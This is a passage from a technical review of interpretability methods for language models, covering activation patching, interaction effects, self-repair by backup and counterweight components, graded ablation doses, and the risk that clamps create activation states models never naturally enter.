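A component's role can reverse even on a single prompt. In the example from the first section, Huang and Liu restored Qwen3-4B's answer of 17 with two replacements of attention outputs, one covering head 26 of layer 33 and the other covering the remaining 31 heads. Their effects differed mainly because of later MLPs. Huang and Liu also examined the MLPs in layers 34 and 35 separately, and the table shows how much each replacement raised the log-odds of the digit 7 over the digit 5.

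| MLPs clamped | Replacing head 26 | Replacing the other 31 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.153 | 0.034 |
| Layer 34 | 0.088 | 0.062 |
| Layer 35 | 0.069 | 0.010 |
| Both | 0.033 | 0.031 |

Clamping the MLP in layer 34 weakens the effect of head 26 and strengthens the effects of the other heads, so this MLP amplifies the first effect and counteracts the others.

On a second prompt, clamping the layer 34 MLP lowered the effect of the 31 heads by 0.0106 when layer 35 could respond, but raised it by 0.0118 when layer 35 was also clamped. Whether the layer 34 MLP supports or opposes these heads therefore depends on whether layer 35 is clamped. One reason is that layer 35 takes the output of layer 34 as input, so clamping the earlier MLP changes how the later one responds.

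These effects are small, and the evidence comes from two prompts that Huang and Liu had already used in other experiments. They also calculated the single-clamp results from saved activations instead of rerunning the model, so they can't say which number the model would have written in those cases. The experiment shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often it does.

### Removing the interaction or reporting it

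Denoising gives a score that excludes the interaction, but that score is close to zero for heads such as 8.6 and 5.5, whose contribution is almost entirely interaction. Averaging the denoising and noising effects would split the interaction evenly between the mediator and its bypass. The OR, AND and additive circuits would then all score 2 out of 4, so the score would no longer distinguish them.

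Choosing closer prompts makes the interaction smaller but tests less of the mechanism. With swapped names, the two rankings of heads in the indirect-object task nearly agree. But both prompts then repeat a name, so all four induction heads fall outside the top 26 under noising, including head 5.5, which ranked second with unrelated names.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues instead recommend treating the interaction as a finding, as Ikram and VanderWeele had proposed in epidemiology. In the indirect-object circuit, its sign and size together with the denoising score pick out three broad patterns:

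- Name movers have large denoising effects and negative interactions, because other components make up for much of their loss.
- The heads that detect repetition have denoising effects near zero and positive interactions, because they work only through other heads.
- Negative name movers have negative denoising effects and positive interactions, because the harm they do is smaller when the rest of the model processes the clean prompt.

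Reporting both effects is the better default, because readers can calculate the interaction from the two effects but not from a single score. It also takes little compute, since measuring both effects for every head in GPT-2 small requires 288 clamped runs per pair of prompts. Papers should then cite the denoising effect to support a claim that a head can produce the answer alone, and the noising effect to support a claim that the model relies on the head.

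The patterns are harder to interpret in a less well understood circuit. Wang and colleagues had already worked out what each group of heads does, partly by removing whole groups, so Vaidvanathan and colleagues could check the interactions against known roles. If a function is spread over many components, each interaction mixes several relationships and may have no simple meaning.

Identifying which components interact also takes far more computation than detecting that some do. Removing each pair of heads in turn in GPT-2 small takes 10,296 runs per prompt, which is feasible for a small model. Testing every possible combination would take about 2 × 10⁴³ runs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues acknowledge that only a full search is guaranteed to account for all interactions, and that this is infeasible for current models. Treating the circuit's seven groups of heads as units would reduce the number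 of combinations to 128, but this requires knowing the groups in advance.

Treating heads as a group also assumes that they behave alike. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested the four backup heads that most resemble name movers, all of which have negative interactions with the rest of the model. Three of them had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another backup head, 11.2, hurts the model by 0.36 points in the normal clean run but helps it by 0.24 when the name movers are removed.

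## When later components compensate for the clamp

After a clamp, later components recompute their outputs, and the new outputs can offset part of the loss. This is called *self-repair*, and it makes the answer change by less than the clamped component had contributed to it. For example, backup head 11.2 in GPT-2 small hurts the answer while the name movers are present but helps it once they are removed.

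### One component and one compensator

Suppose head A adds 3 to the logit difference on the clean prompt and nothing on the contrast prompt. A later head, C, takes A's output as input and could compensate for its loss in two ways:

- A **counterweight** always writes −⅔ of what A writes, so it writes −2 in the clean run.
- A **backup** writes nothing while A supplies the name. If the prompt calls for the name and A hasn't supplied it, the backup writes 2.

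| Run | Score with a counterweight (A + C) | Score with a backup (A + C) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 3 − 2 = 1 | 3 + 0 = 3 |
| A noised, C recomputes | 0 + 0 = 0 | 0 + 2 = 2 |
| A noised, C frozen at its clean value | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

Noising A causes a 1-point drop in both cases, although A had written 3 points. The 1 point is A's total indirect effect, which includes the route through C. The 3 points are A's *direct contribution*, which is what A writes towards the answer when all later components are frozen. Papers on self-repair usually call this the "direct effect", but in mediation analysis that term means the effect through routes that avoid the mediator.

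Comparing noising with denoising can detect the backup but not the counterweight. With the counterweight, denoising A adds 1 point and noising it removes 1 point, so the interaction is zero. With the backup, denoising A adds 3 points, because the contrast prompt doesn't require the name and C stays inactive. A researcher who finds no interaction could be missing a large counterweight.

### From backup heads to noisy repair

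The first known examples were the backup name movers that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. When the name movers were disabled, the negative name movers also lowered the correct name's score less. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this, because it randomly switches off parts of a network during training, so the network benefits from spare capacity.

*The Hydra Effect* found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, which was trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, the study replaced the output of one layer at a time, at the last token, with that layer's output on other prompts, and compared the resulting fall in the top token's logit with the layer's direct contribution to that logit. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. One would expect it to be at least as large, since damaging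 a layer should also harm the later layers that use its output.

When the clamp covered attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 raised the answer's logit more than usual, while the other attention layers barely changed. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top token's logit, lowered it less. For clamps at middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked the clamped layer's direct contribution most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. Nearly all the compensation there came from MLPs, so it looked more like reduced suppression than like another component taking over the clamped layer's role.

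In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) moved from whole layers and one kind of prompt to individual heads and ordinary text, in several families of models. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the clamped head's direct contribution to it. If replacing a head's output removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

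Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Later components restored anywhere from almost nothing to more than the head had contributed. When they restored more, the clamp improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct contributions, the contribution hardly predicted the effect of the clamp.

Part of the repair came from the final normalisation factor, which usually falls because removing a head's output shrinks the residual stream. If S is the factor before the clamp and S′ the factor after it, and no other component responds, then

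change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct contribution.

Suppose the original logit is 10, the head contributed 1, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.2 − 1.02 = −0.82 instead of −1, so a 2% change in the factor hides 18% of the head's contribution. On the tokens where one head of Pythia-160M mattered most, the factor shrank 91% of the time when the replacement came from other text and every time when the replacement was zero.

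Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation compensates for around 30% of a head's direct contribution. They treat this as a rough figure because they had to limit each token's share to between 0% and 100% before averaging. Without the limit, tokens where the head contributed very little produced enormous percentages.

Individual neurons in the final MLP also compensated for the removed head. These neurons had been lowering the correct token's score, and they lowered it less once the head was removed. In Llama-7B, the most responsive of the layer's 11,008 neurons made up for at least 10% of one head's direct contribution in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differed between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their effects largely cancelled out.

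Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. For backup heads, they suggested that several heads can do the same job, and that the first to do it removes the signal that it still needs doing. When they gave the backup heads the input that the name movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names. On ordinary text, the backups sometimes copy names even with nothing clamped. This explanation is less plausible for previous-token and induction heads, which seemed to show little self-repair.

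### Clamping by degrees

All these experiments compared only an intact component with a removed one, so they can't show whether a compensator responds gradually or switches on at some level of damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, therefore varied the strength of the clamp. They argue that compensation comes from a steady opposition already present before any damage.

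Ahmad and colleagues gave four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters a statement and asked whether it was true or false. The statements came in pairs that differed in only one attribute, such as "The Space Needle is in Seattle" and "The Space Needle is in Boston". In each model, they identified a *core* of one or two MLP neurons. Giving the core its value from the paired prompt removed 53% to 57% of the model's separation between true and false statements.

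The *dose*, written λ, places any clamp of the core on a scale set by the pair:

core value = midpoint + (λ/2) × (clean value − paired value).

The core has its clean value at λ = +1, the midpoint between the clean and paired values at λ = 0, and its paired value at λ = −1. If a neuron's clean value is 5 and its paired value is 1, the midpoint is 3, and setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of λ = −1.5, which goes beyond the paired value. If the two values are 3.1 and 2.9, zeroing gives a dose of −30. Zeroing a neuron on every prompt therefore applies very different doses across prompts, as does replacing its value with a dataset mean or with values from unrelated text.

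To measure what a later direction does at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues clamped twice, with the second clamp inside the model that the first had altered:

1. Run the prompt with the core clamped to the dose, and record the *margin*, the average logit of the correct answer's tokens minus that of the wrong answer's.
2. Run the partner prompt with its core at the mirror position, equally far from the midpoint on the other side. Record the activation of the later direction.
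3. Run the original prompt again with the core at the same dose, and clamp the later direction to the value from step 2.
4. Subtract the new margin from the margin in step 1.

The result is the direction's contribution at that dose. It is positive if the direction supports the correct answer and negative if it opposes it. Ahmad and colleagues then fitted a straight line to the contributions at doses of +1, 0 and −1:

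contribution = constant + slope × λ.

True and false statements had separate constants but shared one slope. A direction with a negative slope becomes more helpful as the core's signal weakens, and Ahmad and colleagues call any such direction a counterweight. A direction with a positive slope is a *relay*, which passes the core's signal on.

The later directions were chosen from the weights alone, as the ones that most strongly promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. Of the 81 that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero: 52 had a negative slope, and the other 16, the relays, had a positive one. For each model, the table gives the whole model's separation between true and false statements, then the contribution of one later neuron. Each value is in logits and is the sum of the results for the true and the false statement.

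| Model | Whole model, clean | Neuron at λ = +1 | Neuron at λ = −1 | Neuron at λ = −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.78 | −0.10 | +0.04 | +0.25 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.50 | −2.1 | +1.1 | +3.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.76 | −5.7 | −1.0 | +8.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.59 | −1.5 | +0.1 | +3.2 |

Each neuron opposes the correct answer in the intact model and opposes it less, or supports it, when the core is clamped to its paired value. The sizes of these effects differ greatly, and Llama's is negligible compared with the 4.1 logits that clamping the core removes. Qwen's neuron supports the answer only when the clamp pushes the core well beyond any value that either prompt produces.

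### Is the opposition there before the damage?

The count of 68 directions is limited evidence for a straight line, because the test checked only whether the slope was zero. Ahmad and colleagues ran a better test after fixing the lines, using doses of +½ and −½. The lines accounted for 65% to 91% of the variance in these new averages, depending on the model, and typically missed by 9% of a direction's range. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that curves fitted the same points better, so the result shows a smooth and roughly linear response but does not establish that it is a straight line. Beyond λ = −1, most responses levelled off.

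The mirrored clamp in step 2 also makes a straight line easier to obtain. Consider a later neuron that is silent while the core is on the "true" side of its midpoint, and becomes active in proportion to the distance once the core crosses over. On a true statement, this neuron switches on only after the clamp has removed the core's whole signal:

| Dose | Activation on the true statement | Activation on its partner | Difference |
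|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| +½ | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −½ | ½ | 0 | +½ |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |

The procedure measures the effect of the difference between the two activations, which is exactly linear even though neither activation is. In the clean runs, this neuron opposes the correct answer on false statements and does nothing on true ones, so it is a standing counterweight for half the prompts and a backup for the other half. Plotting its activation on each prompt separately would show this. The test does give evidence against some other switches. For example, if the neuron turned on only at λ = −½, the difference would stay at zero from +½ to −½, and the fitted line would miss the two new doses by 25% of the range.

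A negative slope doesn't establish that a component opposes the answer in the intact model, since a backup that responds gradually has one too. The contribution at λ = +1, where the model is intact, distinguishes the two. It is clearly negative for the neurons in the first table, which supports the paper's account of them. But one neuron in layer 24 of Mistral has a constant of 0.095 and a slope of −0.093, so its line gives a contribution of almost zero in the intact model and 0.19 at λ = −1, as expected of a backup. Another direction in Mistral, from a head in layer 22, supports the answer by 0.22 in the intact model and by 0.39 at λ = −1. Ahmad and colleagues count both as counterweights.

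They also show that a direction's slope tends to be steeper when the input weights of its component align with what the core writes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This is good evidence that the coupling comes from the trained weights rather than the procedure. It can't distinguish standing opposition from a switch, because a backup's tendency to respond would also come from the weights.

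The indirect-object circuit is a useful second test, since Wang and colleagues had already assigned roles to its heads. Ahmad and colleagues used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged. Seven of the ten heads they tested in the last two layers followed the law, all with negative slopes:

| Head | Role according to Ahmad and colleagues | Slope |
|---|---|---|
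| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 |
| 11.2 | Backup name mover | −0.127 |
| 10.2 | Backup name mover | −0.084 |
| 11.6 | Backup name mover | −0.058 |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 |
| 11.9 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | −0.018 |

Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope and lowers the correct name's score in the intact model, so the standing-opposition account fits it well. The account fits head 10.0 badly, because that head is a name mover and already helps the answer in the intact model. Head 11.6 isn't among the eight backups that Wang and colleagues listed. Heads 10.1 and 10.6 are on that list, but they are two of the three heads that didn't follow the law, and the clamp had no measurable effect on them.

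Ahmad and colleagues present the law as the single explanation that Rushing and Nanda had thought unlikely. Uneven doses could account for some of the earlier noise, since Rushing and Nanda took replacement values from unrelated text. But the lines describe averages over hundreds of matched pairs, which can be smooth even when individual cases vary, and much of the earlier noise was between individual tokens. In the new results, normalisation accounted for at most 4.5% of the change in the three directions examined. This doesn't conflict with the earlier 30%, because exchanging a neuron's value needn't shrink the residual stream as removing a head's output does.

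The paper is a preprint, and most of its evidence comes from one true-or-false task with a single answer token. It makes a strong case that some apparent repair comes from releasing opposition that was already present. It doesn't rule out a role for backups and normalisation, so the older view that repair is a mixed process still fits the evidence better.

### Clamping the source and the compensator together

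Paired clamps can tell a counterweight from a backup in a particular case. They use the same two matched prompts throughout and treat the source, A, and the suspected compensator, C, separately and together. For the example at the start, the changes from the clean score are:

| Clamp | Counterweight | Backup | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A noised, C recomputes | −1 | −1 | How far the answer relies on A once later components have responded |
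| A noised, C frozen at its clean value | −3 | −3 | How much A contributes by routes that avoid C |
| C noised alone | +2 | 0 | Whether C opposes the answer, supports it or does nothing in the intact model |
| A and C both noised | −1 | −3 | How far the answer relies on the two together |

The first two rows show that C compensates for A, but they are the same whether C is a counterweight or an idle backup. Noising C alone distinguishes the two cases, because the score rises if C is a counterweight and stays the same if it is an idle backup.

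Subtracting the first row from the last gives the effect of noising C when A is also noised. This is 0 for the counterweight, which no longer has anything to oppose, and −2 for the backup, which had been supplying 2 points. Showing that C takes over A's job requires this last comparison. A larger drop from noising both isn't enough by itself, because two components that always contribute independently would also produce a larger drop.

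A real compensator can both stop opposing the output and start supporting it. When the name movers are disabled, the contribution of head 11.2 shifts by 0.60, of which 0.36 comes from no longer opposing the output and 0.24 from new support.

A joint clamp can also expose a compensator that hides another component's response. In the indirect-object experiment, negative name mover 11.10 was the only head whose contribution followed a clear curve as the dose changed. Ahmad and colleagues suspected that 11.10 responded to the name movers largely through head 10.7. When they clamped 10.7 along with the core, a straight line explained 97% of the variance, up from 41%, and the slope went from −0.07 to −0.27. When 10.7 was free to respond, it had hidden most of 11.10's own response to the name movers.

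These designs require a candidate for C, and clamping components one at a time is a poor way to find one. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the 141 heads of GPT-2 small other than the three name movers. When it ranked them by the effect of removing each head from the intact model, a random backup head had a 60% chance of ranking above a random non-backup head, where 50% is chance. Ranking heads by how much that effect grew once the name movers were gone raised this to 94%. Because this search selects the heads whose effects grew most, a researcher should measure those effects again on new prompts.

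The search works less well when compensation is spread over many components. The neurons that Rushing and Nanda found changed from prompt to prompt, so a fixed list of them would miss much of the compensation. Freezing whole later MLPs, as Huang and Liu did, covers every neuron in those layers but doesn't show which ones responded. The source can also be spread over several components. In Gemma, the later directions that opposed the answer shifted by an average of 0.43 when Ahmad and colleagues gave both core neurons their paired values, but by only 0.34 or 0.13 when they clamped one and left the other free. Clamping only part of a source can therefore make the components that compensate for it look weaker than they are.

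## When a clamp creates a state the model never enters

A clamp can put the model in an *off-distribution state*, one that no prompt would produce. Later components still respond to that state, and the model may reach the expected answer through a computation it never uses on ordinary text. This risk is hard to avoid because noising and denoising deliberately combine one prompt's mediator with the other prompt's bypass.

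### How two natural states make an unnatural one

Grant and colleagues give the example of a model whose natural states fill a disc of radius r centred on (0, 0). Suppose a researcher patches the first coordinate of one state into another. If the donor is (r, 0) and the recipient is (0, r), the result is (r, r). Both original states are on the edge of the disc, but the patched state is r√2 from the centre, about 41% farther out.

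Some swaps stay inside the disc, such as those between states near its centre, but Grant and colleagues prove that at least one swap will leave the natural region unless the region contains every combination of its coordinates' values. Among convex shapes, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes meet this condition. Language-model activations probably don't meet it, because the properties of a text constrain one another. A word that is a past-tense verb can't also be a plural noun, so a swap between two words could create a combination that never occurs.

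Using prompts that produce closer states limits how far the mixture can be from a state the model enters. If the two states are at 40° and 50° on the edge of the disc, instead of 0° and 90°, the worst mixture is outside the disc by only 8% of its radius. In general, when a researcher swaps the coordinate along one direction, the squared distances from the mixture to the two original states add up to the squared distance between those states. The distance from the mixture to the nearer state is therefore at most 0.71 times the distance between the two states.

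Only replacing the whole residual stream at every position always avoids mixing, and that clamp has a share of 100% whatever the model does.

### How far common methods move activations

Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered activations for three methods to test whether real interventions cause divergence. They applied mean-difference patching, which adds the difference between two conditions' average activations, at every layer of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They also replaced activations in layer 25 of that model with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, without editing any feature. Finally, they swapped subspaces that distributed alignment search (DAS) had learned in another Llama-based model.

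Grant and colleagues mainly used the Earth Mover's Distance, the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. Because two sets of natural activations also differ somewhat, their baseline was the distance between the natural states that the interventions should imitate and the other natural activations. For all three methods, the altered activations were farther from the natural ones than this baseline. Grant and colleagues stress that this establishes only that divergence is common, and that the methods' conclusions may still be correct.

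### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Divergence is *harmless* if it doesn't affect later computation. For example, the next weight matrix might map the unusual part of the state to zero. Or later layers might use only the sign of a coordinate, so moving it from 2 to 5 creates a new combination of values but can't change the output.

A clamped state that the model never enters naturally is *pernicious* in two cases. The clamp may activate a *hidden pathway*, a unit, direction or circuit that is inactive on natural inputs but now influences the answer. Or it may cause a *dormant* change, which has no visible effect in the test but alters the model's behaviour in another context.

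Grant and colleagues constructed a small network in which both happen. Its activation has four numbers, a, b, c and d, which feed three units. Each unit outputs the value below if it is positive and zero otherwise:

- unit 1: 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d − 0.5
- unit 2: b − 0.5
- unit 3: a + b − c − d

The score is the sum of the three outputs, and a positive score means class A. Each class has two natural states. The average A state minus the average B state is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The last two rows show the result of adding this difference to the B states.

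| State | (a, b, c, d) | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A state | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A state | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| First B state | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second B state | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B state, patched | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

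The patch turns both B states into A, but the first changes only because of unit 3, which is inactive in all four natural states. A researcher who looked only at the scores would count both results as confirmation.

For the dormant change, Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, which competes with A and B. Its score is the output of unit 3, plus a number that depends on the context, minus 1. After the patch on the first B state, the network answers A when the context number is below 0.75 and C when it is above. No natural state leads to C until the number exceeds 1.25. If every test context had a number below 0.75, the patch would seem to work as the researcher intended.

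A possible safeguard is to move the patched state to the nearest point between the two natural A states and check whether the effect survives. For the first B state, that point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which scores 0. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that divergence had caused the effect. But the second patched state moves to the same point and also loses its effect, even though it had worked through unit 1, as the first natural A state does. The point is a mixture that the network never produces, so this safeguard can reject an effect that works through a normal unit.

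### How large a clamp can get

Swaps between real runs at least insert values that occur naturally, while steering often inserts values that don't. When Templeton and colleagues clamped features in Claude 3 Sonnet to extreme strengths, such as 100 times the observed maximum, the model produced nonsense, but smaller multiples could give coherent results. For example, they gave the model code that multiplied 1 by 2 and clamped a feature for addition to five times its maximum. The model answered 3 and explained that the function returned the sum. In another test, they gave it code with a bug and clamped a feature for coding errors to minus five times its maximum, a value the encoder can't produce because it never outputs negative strengths. The model then predicted what the code would have printed without the bug.

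A fixed clamp can also change a feature in opposite directions on different prompts. Clamping a feature to 5 weakens it where its strength was 8 and strengthens it where it was 0. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) avoided this by adding a fixed amount instead. Steering one feature could still disturb others. Across four models, statistics computed before steering, such as how closely other features' directions cluster around the chosen feature's direction, helped predict how far the disturbance would spread.

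The function vectors from the first section were 77 times as large as the natural change in Qwen2.5-7B and 26 times as large in Llama-3.1-8B. Almost any change that large might affect the answer, so Shih and colleagues tested other vectors of the same length at the same layer, using 64 prompts per model. The table gives each vector's effect as a share of the gain from copying in the correct prompt's activations at that layer and every later one.

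| Vector added | Qwen, past tense | Llama, Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector for the task | 54% | 82% |
| The prompt's own natural change, scaled up | 61% | −10% |
| Average natural change on other prompts, scaled up | 61% | 9% |
| Function vector for a different task | 67% | −3% |
| Random direction | 18% | −32% |

In Llama, only the function vector for the task had a large positive effect. In Qwen, a vector for a different task worked about as well as the right one, so the effect isn't evidence that the vector encodes the past-tense task in particular. The Llama vector had almost no effect at its natural size, so even the Llama result doesn't show that steering reproduces a natural state.

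Adding a large vector might still cause the model to build its own representation of the task. To test this, Shih and colleagues added a vector at its usual layer and subtracted it at a later one. The subtraction removes the vector but leaves whatever the layers in between added in response. If those layers had built a lasting representation of the task, the effect should remain.

They ran this test on 14 vectors, seven per model, that had shown a clear steering effect. In every case, subtracting the vector eliminated the task-specific effect unless they subtracted it late in the network. Much of the effect first survived when they subtracted the vector at blocks 22 to 24 of 28 in Qwen, and at blocks 18 to 25 in Llama. Matched comparison vectors had begun to affect the answer well before those depths, so the effect surviving there isn't good evidence of a task state either.

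The result is evidence against a quick conversion, but it doesn't prove that the push works unnaturally. Ordinary information can also stay in the residual stream until a late layer uses it, and subtracting it early would remove its effect too. In a second experiment, Shih and colleagues assigned the correct answer to one of two arbitrary labels and then swapped the labels. Without steering, the models followed the assignment on 93% and 70% of pairs, but the effect of steering did not switch with the assignment. The vector therefore doesn't act as a general signal for "the correct answer".

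### What an unnatural state can still show

Clamps that leave the natural range can reasonably be defended. The later layers apply the same trained weights to any state, so their response is a fact about the model. When Templeton and colleagues clamped a feature to make Claude add the numbers in a multiplication function, they showed that later layers can use that feature's direction to produce addition. The natural range also depends on the sample, and a state that never occurs on a few hundred test prompts might occur on other text.

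This defence holds for claims about control and about what later layers can read, but not for the claim that the model uses the direction in its ordinary processing. Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour needs to know that the clamp works reliably, and may not care whether any prompt has the same effect.

In another example from Grant and colleagues, a layer computes y = h₁ − h₂ + ½h₃ + ½h₄, and h₁ always equals h₂ on natural inputs, so they cancel. The state (1, 1, 1, 1) gives y = 1, and (3, 3, −1, −1) gives y = −1. Patching only h₂ from the second state into the first gives (1, 3, 1, 1), a state that never occurs on natural inputs. Its output is y = −1, the same as the second state's. So h₂ can control the output, and its share of the effect is 100%, but on natural inputs the output depends entirely on h₃ and h₄. Grant and colleagues think such exact cancellation is unlikely in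 practice.

The defence also doesn't support the claim that steering restores the model's own internal state. Shih and colleagues compared a function vector with a direct edit to the stored state in one version of their puzzle. Both usually produced the intended next state, the function vector on 64% of held-out items and the direct edit on 80%. But the function vector made a change 2.2 times as large, and only 6% to 13% of its squared length lay in the subspace that held the stored state. The researchers could tell the two apart only because they had already located that state.

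### Closer prompts and smaller steps

The simplest remedy is to take replacement values from real runs on closely matched prompts. Unlike adding random noise to the token vectors, this inserts values the model actually produces and keeps the mixed state close to the states in both original runs. The mixed state may still be one the model never enters, and very similar prompts can leave part of the mechanism untested, as the swapped names in the indirect-object task showed.

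A graded clamp moves the activation in steps from its own value towards the donor's, using doses between +1 and −1 on the scale Ahmad and colleagues used. If the answer changes only when the clamp goes past the donor's value, the experiment supports a claim about steering rather than mediation.

An effect within the range can still come from a hidden pathway, and the shape of the response may not reveal it. In the small network above, adding a growing fraction of the mean difference to the first B state has no effect until the fraction passes two-thirds, when unit 3 switches on. Moving that state towards the first A state also has no effect until it is two-thirds of the way there, when unit 1 switches on. Telling the two cases apart requires checking which units are active, as Grant and colleagues recommend.

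### Checking the distance from natural states

Researchers can also measure whether a clamped activation is unusually far from natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) did this for steering, patching and noising in Gemma 3. The altered activations had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the originals and were between 0.91 and 1.10 times as long. Across 3,000 natural trials, the middle 90% of pairs had similarities from 0.997 to 1.000 and length ratios from 0.90 to 1.11. The altered lengths are within the natural range, but a similarity just above 0.99 would fall below the range for natural pairs.

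The study's control is more informative because the same interventions at the next token caused similar shifts but changed the model's stated confidence much less. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation, though a hidden pathway could still start at the first token.

The choice of threshold also matters. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying models that score responses, measures distance in standard deviations after adjusting for correlations between dimensions, and flags anything above 2. If activations are normally distributed in d dimensions, their typical distance is about √d, or 64 for 4,096 dimensions. A threshold of 2 would then flag almost every natural activation. The library labels a flagged clamp pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference, so a clamp on a genuine mediator would get that label too. Comparing the clamped state with held-out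 natural states would give a better threshold.

Even a well-calibrated distance may be the wrong warning sign. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted pathways in four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could respond to unusual states. Liu and Chen switched them off after a successful clamp to tell whether the success had depended on them. The tasks were subject-verb agreement and choosing between "he" and "she".

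Distance from natural states was a poor warning that a success depended on a planted pathway. On the pronoun task, two common distance measures ranked a pathway-dependent success as farther away than a genuine one 21% to 46% of the time, where chance is 50%. Their best result on either task was 62%. Liu and Chen suggest that the planted pathways allowed small, typical-looking changes to alter the decision, while genuine successes often required larger changes.

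A test on later layers worked better. The test reran the model after a clamp, kept each later MLP neuron within its range on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the preference for that answer disappeared. When the pathway pushed individual neurons outside their usual ranges, the loss was larger for pathway-dependent successes than for genuine ones 82% to 100% of the time. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual, the figure fell to between 39% and 70% in the three larger models.

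Liu and Chen then applied the test to unmodified models. With ordinary patching, mean-difference patching and trained directions, at most 0.8% of successes in any model and task relied heavily on out-of-range neurons. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B on verb agreement. When they barred DAS from the direction it had previously found and from the activations' main direction of variation, 49 of 154 successes relied on out-of-range activity. These 49 are only candidates for hidden pathways, partly because later components may compensate when the test restricts the neurons.

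The results are evidence against hidden pathways that involve out-of-range neurons, at least on these tasks. They provide little evidence about unusual combinations of ordinary values, because the same test caught 80% to 94% of the planted cases with out-of-range neurons but at most 2.6% of the others.

### Training directions to stay near natural states

Searching for a direction can make the problem worse, as the subspace illusion suggests. Liu and Chen trained distributed alignment search (DAS) on models with planted pathways that drove neurons out of range. On the pronoun task, 81% to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through those pathways.

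Grant and colleagues add a penalty called the *counterfactual latent loss* to the training objective. For each swap, they find natural states that already have the combination of values the swap should produce, and average them. The loss increases as the swapped state differs more from this average in position or direction. In the Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the Earth Mover's Distance without reducing the accuracy of the swaps.

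They also tested a version of the loss that applies only to the dimensions a learned subspace treats as causal. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this loss alone lowered the distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. It also produced directions that transferred better to classes with different spacing. Across 30 training runs, greater divergence was associated with worse transfer and accounted for 73% of the variation in transfer accuracy.

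The method needs natural examples of the target combination. The language-model dataset contained so few that Grant and colleagues had to generate more, and a combination that never occurs would have none. They also warn that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways, which fits Liu and Chen's results.

Liu and Chen instead penalised unusual activity in later MLPs. On the pronoun task in GPT-2 small, at least 98.5% of DAS successes came mainly through out-of-range planted pathways without the penalty, compared with under 5% with it. The success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. But when they also barred the search from the directions that carried the genuine signal, at least 92% of the remaining successes still came mainly through planted pathways. The penalty therefore helps the search select the model's own mechanism only if that mechanism is available at the site.

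## Claims about behaviour over generated text

Liu and Chen scored a choice between two words, and most experiments so far also measure the output at a single token. But claims about sycophancy, refusal or honesty concern answers of a hundred tokens or more. A language model takes each token it writes as input for the next, so a clamp that changes an early word also changes the model's input from then on.

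### The text itself becomes a mediator

Suppose a clamp raises the chance that an answer begins with "Sorry" from 10% to 90% and does nothing else. If the model always refuses after "Sorry" and never refuses otherwise, the refusal rate rises by 80 percentage points. The clamp affects the rest of the answer only by changing the first word, so the clamped and unclamped models would continue in the same way if given the same first word.

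The four-run definitions still apply, with the clamp as the input and the text generated so far as the mediator. The total effect is the difference between the clamped and unclamped models when each generates its own text. The clamp's pure direct effect on later words is the difference when both models are given the unclamped model's text, and its total direct effect is the difference when both are given the clamped model's text. In this example, both direct effects are zero.

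When the two answers diverge, their token positions also stop matching. The tenth token may be a verb in one answer and a comma in the other, so copying an activation across would insert information about a different token. One remedy is to give the paired run the same text. At each step, the researcher feeds the answer so far to the model under the other prompt and copies the activation at the last token. The positions then match, but the paired run may be processing text that the model would never have generated from that prompt.

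A changed answer is also weak evidence of a large effect. If a model always outputs its highest-scoring token and two candidates nearly tie, a shift of 0.01 logits can change which one it outputs, and the two answers may have little in common after that token.

### Three ways to score a long answer

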